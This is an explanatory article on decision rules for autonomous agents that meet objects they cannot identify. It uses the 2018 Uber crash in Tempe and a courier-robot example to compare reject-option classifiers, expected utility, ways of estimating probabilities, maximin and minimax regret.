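# Decision rules for agents acting on percepts they cannot identify

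## What can an agent do when it cannot tell what it perceives?

An autonomous agent, such as a self-driving car, a delivery robot or a piece of software, acts on percepts, the outputs of its perception system. A percept might be a label for an object ahead. An agent can recognize only a limited set of categories, so sooner or later it meets something that fits none of them, which produces an unidentified percept. The agent must still do something, even if it only stops. Decision theory, the study of choice when the outcome is uncertain, offers several competing rules for choosing what to do. Only some of these rules need a probability for each thing the object might be.

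On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test vehicle, a Volvo running experimental self-driving software, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown, but it never labelled her a pedestrian.

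| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Left lane and static, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
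| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and in its way |

The labels mattered because the software used them to predict movement. Each label came with a typical goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was expected to continue along that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's tracking history, meaning its past positions. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded this history and treated the object as new. An "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as standing still and ignored it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. The woman was walking across the road the whole time, but until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software never predicted that she would be in the car's lane.

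At that point the software planned to steer around her. Three tenths of a second later the label had changed back to bicycle, and the steering plan no longer worked. Avoiding her now required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared. In such emergencies the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber called this pause action suppression and had added it out of concern that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The software was designed to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, so it planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

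The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, rather than the labelling. She was streaming a television show on her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber later changed the system so that an object keeps its tracking history when its label changes, and removed the one-second pause. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version, which identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was Uber's own simulation, and because the new version contained other improvements, it is unclear how much keeping the tracking history contributed.

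So the Tempe software had a label for things it could not identify, but it had no good way to decide what to do next.

### How a classifier arrives at "unknown"

The simplest kind of classifier has no such label. Its designers train it on a fixed list of categories, and for each new image it computes one raw score per category. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the raw scores *z* into shares that add up to 1:

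share of category *k* = exp(*z_k*) / Σ_j exp(*z_j*)

The classifier then reports the category with the largest share. Suppose a robot knows tarmac, grass and puddles, and the raw scores for a patch of ground are 2, 1 and 0.5. The shares come to 63%, 23% and 14%, and the robot reports tarmac. If every score were 5 lower, as might happen with a patch that resembles nothing on the list, the robot would still report tarmac at 63%, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (Liu, Robertson and colleagues, 2021) calls the premise behind such a design the closed-world assumption, meaning that no new category will appear once the system is in use.

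Open-set recognition drops that assumption. The usual method leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a score for how familiar the input looks. If the score falls below a threshold, the system outputs "unknown" instead of a category. The familiarity score can be the largest share, the largest raw score (which does change with the subtraction of 5), or a measure of distance from the training examples. Liu and colleagues measure an object's novelty by its distance from the nearest known category, and count the object as new once that distance reaches the threshold. The choice of score is unsettled, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 of them.

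With any threshold, the system can make two kinds of error. It can accept an unfamiliar thing as known (a missed unknown) or reject a thing it knows (a false flag). A stricter threshold produces fewer missed unknowns but more false flags, so researchers tend to fix the rate of one error and report the other. They commonly set the threshold so that 95% of known images pass and 5% are falsely flagged, then measure the fraction of unfamiliar images that also pass.

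A flag of "unknown" can also cover different situations. The object may fit more than one known category. For example, a woman pushing a bicycle has features of both a pedestrian and a bicycle. If each category gets a share of about 45%, a rule that requires the largest share to reach 50% will flag her as unknown, even though the agent still has good reason to believe that it faces a person, a bicycle or both.

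Alternatively, the object may belong to no known category. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car that encounters a black patch on the road unlike anything it has seen, which turns out to be tar. Here the list of categories gives little guidance. The threshold may not even flag the object, since an unfamiliar object that resembles only one known category will receive a large share for that category.

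Finally, the object may be entirely familiar and the flag simply wrong, as when ordinary tarmac looks strange in low sun.

Even people with time and good tools find it hard to separate these cases. ImageNet-1k is a standard collection of pictures in 1,000 categories. When an earlier project relabelled its 50,000 validation images, annotators marked 474 as belonging to no ImageNet category. Rozumnyi and colleagues asked trained annotators to re-examine those images using reverse image search and machine-written descriptions. They confirmed that 205 showed something outside the list, but 197 contained a listed object and 72 remained ambiguous.

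### What the agent still knows

An agent that cannot name an object can usually still measure it. Lidar and radar give distance, rough size and speed without needing a label. Liu and colleagues argue that, for a car, the most important facts about a new object are whether it moves and whether it is on the road. If the object looks like something the car knows, such as a pig, the car can react as it would to a pig. The agent needs a fallback, an action fixed in advance, only when it can describe nothing useful about the object. For a car, the fallback would be to slow down.

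*Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) explains why designers cannot avoid the problem by extending the list. People will invent new objects after the system ships, owners will use it in places its developers never considered, and familiar events will occur in combinations that nobody tested. The paper proposes giving the system general knowledge and general reactions. For example, the system would know that a box on the floor does not start moving by itself, that a person may, and that there is a limit to how fast a person walks. It can follow a rule such as "slow down when you cannot understand what is happening" without identifying what caused the confusion.

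In Tempe, a series of positions would have been enough to suggest that something was crossing the road. Uber later changed its path prediction to use this information.

Anomaly segmentation, a branch of computer vision that marks the pixels in a road scene that look unfamiliar, also mainly provides location. The method in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) highlights obstacles that a fixed-category system misses. False positives are a persistent weakness, and *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) cites their high rate in existing methods as a reason to develop a new one.

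### How well current systems notice unfamiliar things

The Fi-ImageNet-1k test consists of 655 ImageNet pictures of things outside the 1,000 categories. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish that was originally labeled an electric ray. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried eight conventional classifiers with all 21 familiarity scores. With the threshold set to accept 95% of known images, the best combination still accepted 64.4% of the unfamiliar ones as known. Vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text, did better once the researchers gave them a long list of names for things outside the categories. An image then counts as unfamiliar if it matches those extra names more closely than the known ones. The best of these models still accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images as known.

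These pictures are hard because each had already passed a human check under the wrong label. On 14 older test sets, one strong classifier missed between 1.2% and 48.2% when given the most favourable score for each set. A robot in an ordinary street would probably have a miss rate in that range, and a worse one for close look-alikes. When the researchers supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar things, the best model's misses fell to 6%, so it could evidently tell the images apart and lacked only the right names. An agent in the field cannot have those names ready for something its designers did not foresee.

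A flag is also weak evidence when unfamiliar things are rare. Suppose that 10 in every 1,000 patches of ground a robot meets are of an unfamiliar kind. A threshold that rejects 5% of familiar patches will raise about 50 false flags among the other 990. A detector that misses 51% of the unfamiliar patches catches about 5 of the 10, so roughly one flag in eleven is correct. A detector that misses only 1.2% catches nearly all 10, but still only about one flag in six is correct. How much danger a flag signals depends heavily on how common unfamiliar things are, which the detector does not estimate.

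A model that can describe almost anything may give an object the wrong name instead of reporting it as unknown. The system in *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) adds words to its vocabulary while driving and gives unknown objects readable names, which are more useful than "unknown" if they are right. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) show a picture in which their annotators saw a T-shirt, sunglasses and a bubble, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL both answered "scuba diver". The agent cannot tell from such an answer that it is wrong, so it does not use a fallback.

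Vision-language models differ widely in how many concepts they recognise. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 of them on 560 unusual concepts, including recent inventions, fictional things and familiar things seen from odd viewpoints. They counted a concept as recognised if the model matched the image to its name more strongly than a threshold calibrated on everyday pictures. The models recognised between 1.3% and 79.8% of the images, and between 0.5% and 59.6% of a harder subset. Newer models were not reliably better. On the harder subset, models released in 2022 averaged 48.4%, those from 2023 averaged 41.1% and those from 2025 averaged 52.4%. Luo and colleagues built that subset from images that an older model matched poorly to their names, so low scores on it are partly a result of the selection.

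Models often choose a wrong answer when none of the answers fits, even if "none of the above" is an option. *When No Answer Is Correct* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about videos after removing the right answer. With "none of the above" among the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 60.6% of the time on one set of videos. Without that option, its answers indicated that no option was correct in 1.4% of cases, and most other models' answers did so in almost none. These low rates are weaker evidence of a failure to recognize the problem because the instructions told the models to pick one of the options, but an agent's software often does the same when it asks for a label from a list. Asking Qwen3-VL, a smaller model, to check each option against the video raised its rate of choosing "none of the above" from 17.4% to 48.2%, but made its answers more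 than a hundred times as long. *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern with still images, where the strongest models chose "none of the above" in only about half of the cases where it was correct.

Results for newer models vary widely with the test. *TRAPSBench* (2026) measures two errors: declining to answer when an answer exists, and answering when the model should decline. In one set of results, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly declined in 0.3% of cases, but it declined in only 8.3% of the cases where it should have. The second figure was 27.9% and 66.2% in two other sets of results from the same work. *CDH-Bench* (2026) uses images that contradict common sense. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 scored 63.7% on these images and 93.3% on ordinary ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better on the strange images (90.3%) than on the ordinary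 ones (87.7%). These results don't support a single error rate for current models, so a designer who wants to know how often a particular model gives a wrong name in a particular setting will have to measure it there.

### States, acts and payoffs

The agent must choose an act whether it has a flag, a doubtful name or a few measurements. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) sets out the standard terms that decision theory uses to describe this choice. The agent has a set of acts open to it and a set of states, which are the ways the world might be. Exactly one state is true, but the agent does not know which. A payoff is a number for how good the result of an act is in a given state. The designer must list the states beforehand, so the calculation leaves out any possibility that nobody listed.

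The agent may or may not know how probable each state is. A robot that has crossed 10,000 patches of a certain kind and found a hole under 200 of them can reasonably put the chance of a hole under the next one at 2%. A robot that meets a patch unlike any in its records may be able to say little more than that a hole is possible. The two robots can face the same acts, states and payoffs and still need different rules, because a rule that weighs payoffs by their probabilities cannot be applied in the second case until somebody supplies a number.

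For example, a courier robot carrying a parcel along a pavement might come to a dark patch that it cannot identify. The patch may be firm (such as a stain or a repair in new tarmac), soft (mud or wet cement) or a hole. The robot can cross at normal speed, cross slowly or wait. The payoffs are as follows.

| Act | Firm | Soft | Hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 10 | 2 | −20 |
| Creep | 7 | 5 | −6 |
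| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Probability of the state* | 0.9(1 − *q*) | 0.1(1 − *q*) | *q* |

The units are arbitrary. Waiting has a payoff of 0, because the parcel makes no progress and nothing breaks. Crossing firm ground delivers the parcel on time, for a payoff of 10. Creeping over firm ground takes a little longer, but on soft ground creeping does better than crossing because the wheels are less likely to dig in. If the patch is a hole, a robot at full speed falls in and is seriously damaged, while a creeping robot drops a wheel over the edge and may get out.

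The hazard chance, *q*, is the probability that the patch is a hole. The remaining probability is split 9 to 1 between firm and soft. If *q* is 0.1, for example, the probabilities are 0.81 for firm, 0.09 for soft and 0.10 for a hole. The robot may know *q* from experience, have only a rough guess, or have no idea.

No act is best in every state. On firm ground, crossing is best, with 10 against 7 and 0 for the other two acts. On soft ground, creeping is best, with 5 against 2 and 0. If there is a hole, waiting is best, with 0 against −6 and −20. This is normal in interesting decision problems. Dominitz and Manski quote the statistician Thomas Ferguson, who wrote in 1967 that "situations in which a best decision rule exists are rare and uninteresting."

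Nearly everyone agrees that an agent should never choose a dominated act. One act dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. This rule eliminates nothing in the courier's table, since each of the three acts is best in some state. But it can eliminate acts once the robot learns something about the patch, even without identifying it. If a range sensor shows a solid surface level with the pavement, the robot can rule out the hole. Waiting is then worse than either other act on both firm and soft ground, so the robot only has to choose between creeping and crossing. If the robot instead sees the surface give way under a pebble, it can rule out firm ground, and creeping beats crossing in both remaining states (5 against 2, and −6 against −20). Neither conclusion requires knowing *q* or identifying the patch. While all three states are still possible,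 the robot needs a rule that weighs a gain in one state against a loss in another.

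## What does expected utility advise, and where do its probabilities come from?

Expected utility settles such trade-offs by weighting each payoff by its probability. For each act, the agent multiplies the payoff in every state by the probability of that state and adds up the products. It then picks the act with the highest total. In symbols, the expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ_s *p*(*s*) × payoff(*a*, *s*)

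where the sum runs over all the states *s*.

For the courier robot, the expected utility of crossing is 0.9(1 − *q*) × 10 + 0.1(1 − *q*) × 2 − 20*q*, which simplifies to 9.2 − 29.2*q*. The same calculation for creeping gives 6.8 − 12.8*q*. Waiting has an expected utility of 0 for any *q*.

| Hazard chance *q* | Cross | Creep | Wait | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.74 | 6.16 | 0 | Cross |
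| 0.30 | 0.44 | 2.96 | 0 | Creep |
| 0.60 | −8.32 | −0.88 | 0 | Wait |

Crossing and creeping are equally good when 9.2 − 29.2*q* = 6.8 − 12.8*q*, which gives *q* = 2.4/16.4, or about 0.146. Creeping and waiting are equally good when *q* = 6.8/12.8, or about 0.531. So the robot should cross if *q* is below 0.146, creep if *q* is between 0.146 and 0.531, and wait if *q* is higher.

Expected utility makes sense only if the payoffs already include the designer's attitude to risk. A designer who writes 10 for crossing firm ground, −20 for falling into a hole and 0 for waiting has accepted that waiting is exactly as good as a gamble with a 2/3 chance of firm ground and a 1/3 chance of a hole (2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 20 = 0). A designer who would rather wait than take that gamble should give the hole a payoff below −20.

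The choice of that number matters a great deal. Suppose the hole is an open manhole with someone working below, and crossing it has a payoff of −1,000 instead of −20. The expected payoff of crossing is now 9.2 − 1,009.2*q*, which beats creeping only if *q* is below about 0.0024. If the payoff for creeping into the hole also becomes fifty times worse, at −300, the robot should creep only when *q* is between about 0.0034 and 0.022, and wait when *q* is higher. At a 5% chance of a hole, the robot crossed at full speed in the original example, but now it waits. Maximizing expected utility can therefore produce very cautious behavior, provided that the designer has included the reason for caution in the payoffs.

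### Chow's rule for withholding a label

The same arithmetic can determine whether a classifier should label an object at all. C. K. Chow published the standard rule in 1970. The acts are the possible labels plus "reject", and the states are the categories the object might belong to. A correct label has a loss of 0, a wrong label has a loss of 1, and a rejection has a loss of *c*, which is between 0 and 1.

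If the most probable category has probability *p*, using it as the label has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Rejecting has a certain loss of *c*. The classifier should therefore reject when *p* is at most 1 − *c*. If the loss from a rejection is a fifth of the loss from an error, for example, the classifier should name only objects whose top category has a probability above 80%. With just two categories, rejecting is useful only if *c* is below 0.5, because the more probable category always has a probability of at least 0.5.

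The rule extends easily to the usual case, where some errors are worse than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states it for any table of losses. The classifier picks the label with the lowest expected loss, but rejects if that exceeds the loss from rejecting, *c*. For the woman with the bicycle, a classifier might give 45% to pedestrian, 45% to bicyclist and 10% to vehicle. If every error has a loss of 1, either of the first two labels has an expected loss of 0.55, and with *c* at 0.2 the classifier rejects. But confusing a pedestrian with a bicyclist may matter less, since a car should brake for both. If that error has a loss of only 0.1, the label "pedestrian" has an expected loss of 0.45 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.145, which is below *c*, so the classifier should use it.

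Sometimes a designer cannot say how large a loss a rejection is compared with an error, for instance because errors cause injuries and rejections take up minutes. The designer can instead limit the average loss from errors among accepted objects and accept as many as possible, or fix the share to accept and minimize that average loss. Franc and colleagues proved that both approaches again yield a threshold on expected loss, so the designer still needs probabilities.

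The probabilities are the weak point. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, warns that Chow's rule is best only if the classifier's probabilities are correct, and unsuitable when they are estimated from data, as they nearly always are. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) makes the same point and proposes a separate threshold for each category.

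How much this matters depends on how close the probabilities are to the threshold. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that a classifier with *c* = 0.2 only has to determine whether the top category's probability is above 80%. The decision is the same whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. Similarly, the courier robot only has to determine whether *q* is above or below 0.146.

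A more serious problem arises with objects that belong to none of the known categories, because the classifier's shares add up to 1 across the known categories alone. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, give a simple case in which Chow's rule fails. Suppose an object fits all the known categories equally well. With four known categories, each gets a share of 25%, whether the chance that the object belongs to none of them is 1% or 99%. A threshold on the largest share therefore leads to the same decision in both cases.

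They also derived the rule that a classifier should use when unfamiliar objects occur. It should reject an input *x* when

(1 − *c*_in − *c*_out) × (1 − largest share) + *c*_out × P_out(*x*)/P_in(*x*) > *c*_in

The weights *c*_in and *c*_out reflect how bad the two errors are (rejecting a familiar input and accepting an unfamiliar one) and how common unfamiliar inputs are. The ratio P_out(*x*)/P_in(*x*) measures how much more often inputs like *x* arise from unfamiliar things than from familiar ones. If *c*_out is 0, the ratio has no effect and the rule becomes Chow's rule. If *c*_in is 0.1 and *c*_out is 0.3, a classifier should reject an input with a top share of 95% once the ratio passes about 0.23.

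The designer has not collected examples of the things P_out describes. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) proves that, without assumptions about the data, no learning method can guarantee a rule close to the best one from familiar examples alone, however many it has. The familiar examples look the same whatever the unfamiliar things are like. The paper therefore adds unlabelled inputs recorded while the system is in use, since these include some of the unfamiliar things.

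Another approach is to give "unknown" its own probability before looking at the object. In *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2026) call this prior probability *β* and update it using the system's observations. The result depends heavily on *β*, for the same reason that a flag is weak evidence when unfamiliar things are rare.

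A poor image of something familiar, such as tarmac seen through a dirty lens, can also lead the model to classify it as unknown with near certainty. Erlygin and colleagues therefore add a penalty that marks a rejection as doubtful when the image is poor. With this penalty and separate terms for each kind of error, their score was best or joint best at ranking decisions by how doubtful they were in all their image and audio tests and most of their text tests. The score helps determine how far to trust an "unknown" flag, but it doesn't give the probability that the flagged object is a hole, which the robot still needs.

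### Equal weights

When nothing favours one state over another, the oldest suggestion is to give them all the same probability, which philosophers call the principle of indifference. If firm, soft and hole each have a probability of one third, the expected utility is (10 + 2 − 20)/3 = −2.67 for crossing and (7 + 5 − 6)/3 = 2 for creeping, so the robot creeps.

But the answer depends on how the designer happened to divide up the possibilities. Suppose a second designer, considering the same pavement, splits "hole" into potholes and open drains, with the same payoffs for both. Each of the four states now has probability one quarter, so the chance of some kind of hole rises from one third to one half, and creeping is no better than waiting.

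| States on the list | Chance of a hole | Cross | Creep | Wait | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, soft, hole | 1/3 | −2.67 | 2.00 | 0 | Creep |
| Firm, soft, two kinds of hole | 1/2 | −7.00 | 0.00 | 0 | Creep or wait |
| Firm, soft, three kinds of hole | 3/5 | −9.60 | −1.20 | 0 | Wait |
| Six kinds of firm patch, soft, hole | 1/8 | 5.25 | 5.13 | 0 | Cross |

A designer who lists stains, repairs, shadows, painted marks, wet leaves and metal plates as separate kinds of firm patch thus gets a robot that crosses at full speed, while one who divides holes into many kinds gets a robot that waits. Equal weights can still be reasonable when the states form a natural set of equals, like the faces of a die, but unidentified patches of ground don't form such a set.

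Lengthening the list causes a related problem whether or not the probabilities are equal. As Dominitz and Manski note, probabilities must add up to 1, so every newly recognised possibility takes some probability from the old ones. This also happens when a designer adds a catch-all state for "something else", and the formula doesn't determine how much probability that state should take.

### The chance of meeting a new kind of thing

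Data can do better than counting names. During the Second World War, Alan Turing worked out a way to estimate how often something will turn up that has never turned up before, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next item is of a new kind ≈ *N*₁/*N*

where *N* is the number of items seen so far and *N*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why it works, take one item at random out of the record and ask whether its kind appears anywhere in the rest. It doesn't if that item was the only one of its kind, and this is true of *N*₁ items out of *N*. If the next item comes from the same mixture as the others, it should be new about as often.

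Suppose that engineers sort 10,000 patches from the robot's logs into kinds, and 40 kinds occur exactly once. The estimated chance that the next patch is of a new kind is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. This is a reasonable source for a number like *β*, but it depends on how finely the engineers sort. If they treat every shape of oil stain as a separate kind, *N*₁ will rise. They also have to do the sorting themselves, or at least check it, since the robot's own classifier can't tell one unfamiliar kind from another.

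The robot needs *q*, the chance that a patch is a hole given that it is unidentified. The Good-Turing estimate of 0.4% is the chance that a new kind of patch will turn up, and by the time the robot has to choose an act, an unidentified patch has already turned up. The same estimate is compatible with a *q* of 0.5, in which case the robot should creep, and with a *q* of 0.01, in which case it should cross.

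Since some flags are false, *q* is an average over two groups:

*q* = (share of flags that are correct) × (chance of a hole in a new kind of patch) + (share of false flags) × (chance of a hole in a familiar patch that was flagged)

Suppose that 30% of new kinds of patch are holes, against 1% of the familiar patches that the system flags by mistake. If only one flag in eleven is correct, as with the weaker detector described earlier, *q* is about 0.036 and the robot should cross. If half the flags are correct, *q* is 0.155 and it should creep. Novelty therefore affects the estimate of harm only through the rates at which new and familiar patches turn out to be holes, and someone has to measure those rates by checking what lies under the patches.

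### The record of earlier unidentified patches

The most direct way to estimate *q* is to look at what earlier unidentified patches turned out to be. Suppose the robot's operators have checked 60 of them and found no holes. This makes high values of *q* implausible, though it doesn't prove that *q* is 0. If each unidentified patch has the same chance *q* of being a hole, independently of the others, the probability of finding none in 60 is (1 − *q*)^60. That probability falls to 5% when *q* is about 0.049, so the 95% upper bound on *q* is about 5%. For a record with no bad outcomes, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of cases.

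This is well below the threshold of 0.146, so the robot can cross. Even 19 clean patches would bring the upper bound just under the threshold. One hole among 60 patches would raise the bound to just under 0.08, which is still low enough. For the manhole, where the loss from crossing a hole is 1,000, the bound has to come down to 0.0024, which takes about 1,240 patches without a hole. A worse possible harm requires a longer record to justify the risk, and fewer designers will have a record that long.

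An upper bound is cautious, though, and the expected-utility formula uses the agent's actual probability. A Bayesian, who represents uncertainty with probabilities and updates them on evidence, would start from a prior distribution over the possible values of *q*. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, the probability that the next patch is a hole after *n* clean ones is 1/(*n* + 2), a formula from Pierre-Simon Laplace. This probability falls below 0.146 after only five clean patches and reaches 0.016 after 60.

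Laplace's formula amounts to adding two imaginary patches to the record, one hole and one safe. A more sceptical designer might add five of each, which makes the probability 5/(*n* + 10), and the robot would then need 25 clean patches before crossing. Expected utility depends only on this probability and the payoffs, so two robots that share both must act alike, even if one robot's probability comes from thousands of patches and the other's from a designer's guess.

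All these figures assume that the patches on record are a fair sample, which is doubtful because the robot's caution affects what gets recorded. Suppose it met 100 unidentified patches, crossed 60 safely, and waited at the other 40 until an operator took over, and nobody wrote down what those 40 were. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, recommends first working out what such data show with no assumptions about the missing cases. The share of holes among the 100 could be anywhere from 0 to 0.4, a range that includes the threshold of 0.146. To be sure that the share is below the threshold, the designer must assume that fewer than about 37% of the 40 unchecked patches were holes.

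That may well be true. But the usual shortcut is to assume that the missing cases are like the observed ones, which would put the share at 0. That assumption is hard to defend if the robot waited because the missing patches looked worse. Dominitz and Manski stress that collecting more data in the same way doesn't help. After 10,000 patches with the same proportion missing, the range would still be 0 to 40%. Sending someone to look at a sample of the patches the robot avoided would help.

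Even a complete record may not apply to the next patch. Unidentified patches may have nothing in common except that the system failed to identify them. A record of sixty oil stains in summer is little help in predicting a sheet of ice in January. In *SCOD*, Franc and colleagues left the share of unfamiliar inputs out of their formulation of the problem because it is unknown and often changes over time.

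Improving the system changes the category too. If engineers retrain the classifier to recognise the 60 stains, the patches that remain unidentified will be stranger than before. The old record would then be evidence about patches that the robot now identifies, and *q* for the remaining ones could be much higher. A designer should at least start a new record after each update and keep separate records for different places and seasons. Each record then contains fewer cases, so the upper bounds rise.

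### The case for a single probability

Although *q* is hard to estimate, one reason to use a rule that needs it is long-run performance. If a fleet of robots meets 1,000 unidentified patches and *q* is 0.05, crossing every time earns about 7,740 units, against 6,160 for creeping. No other act does better on average than crossing. This argument depends on the estimate of *q* being accurate. If the true value is 0.30, robots that cross because their designer estimated 0.05 earn 0.44 units per patch, whereas creeping would have earned 2.96.

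Coherence arguments start from conditions that any sensible set of preferences should satisfy, and they don't depend on repetition or on knowing the true frequency. For example, an agent that prefers creeping to crossing and crossing to waiting should prefer creeping to waiting. If two acts have the same payoff in some state, that state should not affect the choice between them. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that an agent whose preferences meet a full list of such conditions chooses as if it assigned a probability to every state and a utility to every result, and maximised expected utility. In *Great Expectations. Part II*, Chu and Halpern describe this as a case for how rational agents should choose, and add that people often don't choose this way.

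An agent with incoherent probabilities can accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose an operator will pay 30 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the patch is a hole, and 80 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it isn't. These prices amount to probabilities of 30% and 80%. If the operator buys both tickets, they pay $1.10 and get back $1, whatever the patch turns out to be. The operator can avoid a guaranteed loss of this kind only if the two probabilities add up to 1.

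This constrains the probabilities only weakly. Probabilities of 1% and 99% pass the test, and so do 60% and 40%, even though the robot should cross in one case and wait in the other. Manski points out that the probabilities in Savage's theorem are constructed from a pattern of choices and need not match anything in the world. An agent can satisfy all of Savage's conditions and still fall into holes repeatedly.

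Critics conclude that when there is little evidence, a precise *q* is invented. Dominitz and Manski call strong conclusions "incredible certitude" when they rest on assumptions that lack a credible basis. They apply the term to Bayesian analyses of missing data, where researchers must choose a prior with little to guide them. For a decision maker who finds no probability credible, Manski recommends listing the possible states and choosing an act that does reasonably well across all of them. Other critics would keep probabilities but allow a range of values for *q*.

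Bayesians reply that the agent can't avoid taking a position on *q*. Under the payoffs in the table, a robot that crosses is acting as if *q* were below 0.146, and a robot that waits is acting as if it were above 0.531. Bayesians think it is better to write the number down, so that colleagues can challenge it and use evidence to correct it, than to leave it implicit in the choice of act. A designer who is unsure about *q* can put a distribution over its values, as in Laplace's formula, and use the record to narrow it.

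The reply is only partly convincing. It shows that some value of *q* would justify what the robot does, but not that anyone had grounds for that value. Averaging over a distribution doesn't solve this if the distribution is itself a guess. The advice to write the number down is still sound, because it lets a designer check whether the guess makes any difference.

The choice of estimate often doesn't change the decision. If 60 clean patches are a fair sample, Laplace's formula gives 1.6%, the more sceptical prior gives 7.1% and the upper bound is about 5%. All three are below the 14.6% threshold, so the robot should cross. If it would lose 1,000 by crossing a hole and still lose 6 by creeping into one, the threshold falls to 0.24% and it should creep on all three estimates. After only ten clean patches, Laplace's formula gives 8% and the sceptical prior gives 25%. With the original payoffs,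 a robot whose designer chose Laplace's formula would cross and one whose designer chose the sceptical prior would creep, and ten patches are too few to settle which designer is right.

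## What do maximin and minimax regret advise without probabilities?

A designer who trusts no estimate of *q* can still choose an act from the payoffs alone. The simplest way is maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in a book of 1950. The designer finds each act's lowest payoff in any state and picks the act whose lowest payoff is highest:

maximin choice = the act *a* with the highest value of min_s payoff(*a*, *s*)

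For the courier robot, the lowest payoffs are −20 for crossing, −6 for creeping and 0 for waiting, so the robot waits.

Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and, as Dominitz and Manski recount, criticised the pessimism of considering only the worst states. He suggested comparing each payoff with the best one available in the same state. The difference is the regret, which despite its name has nothing to do with feelings:

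regret(*a*, *s*) = max_b payoff(*b*, *s*) − payoff(*a*, *s*)

Minimax regret picks the act whose largest regret is smallest. On firm ground, for example, the best available payoff is 10, so creeping, which earns 7, has a regret of 3.

| Act | Regret if firm | Regret if soft | Regret if hole | Largest regret | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0 | 3 | 20 | 20 | −20 |
| Creep | 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | −6 |
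| Wait | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Under minimax regret, the robot creeps, because creeping has the smallest maximum regret, 6. Creeping is the best act only on soft ground, but it is never more than 6 units worse than the best act.

*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems* (2023) lists maximin and minimax regret among the three criteria that researchers routinely use to endorse or discard a decision rule. The third is admissibility, which only excludes dominated choices.

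To apply maximin, the designer only has to know which payoffs are lower than others. The robot waits whether falling into a hole loses 20 units or 1,000. For minimax regret, the designer also has to know how much the payoffs differ. The largest regret from waiting is 10, so the robot creeps only if creeping into a hole has a payoff above −10. For the open manhole, that payoff was −300, so the robot waits under both rules.

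### Maximin and the remote possibility

The main argument for maximin is that it gives the best available guarantee. If the payoffs are right and the list of states is complete, a waiting robot never ends up below 0, and no other act guarantees as much. This guarantee doesn't depend on *q*. Wald's model treats the choice as a game in which an opponent picks the state after seeing the act. This describes some situations well. For example, if vandals cover holes with cardboard to trap robots, they will choose the kind of patch that robots cross. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, recommends the rule to people in charge of health, security or safety.

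No adversary controls an ordinary pavement, and maximin's guarantee can require giving up a lot. The economist John Harsanyi made this objection in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), a critique of the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin to work out which principles of justice people would accept if they didn't know their own place in society. Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but taking it requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Because the Chicago job could lead to death, maximin advises staying in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is. Harsanyi adds that, by the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street or drive over a bridge.

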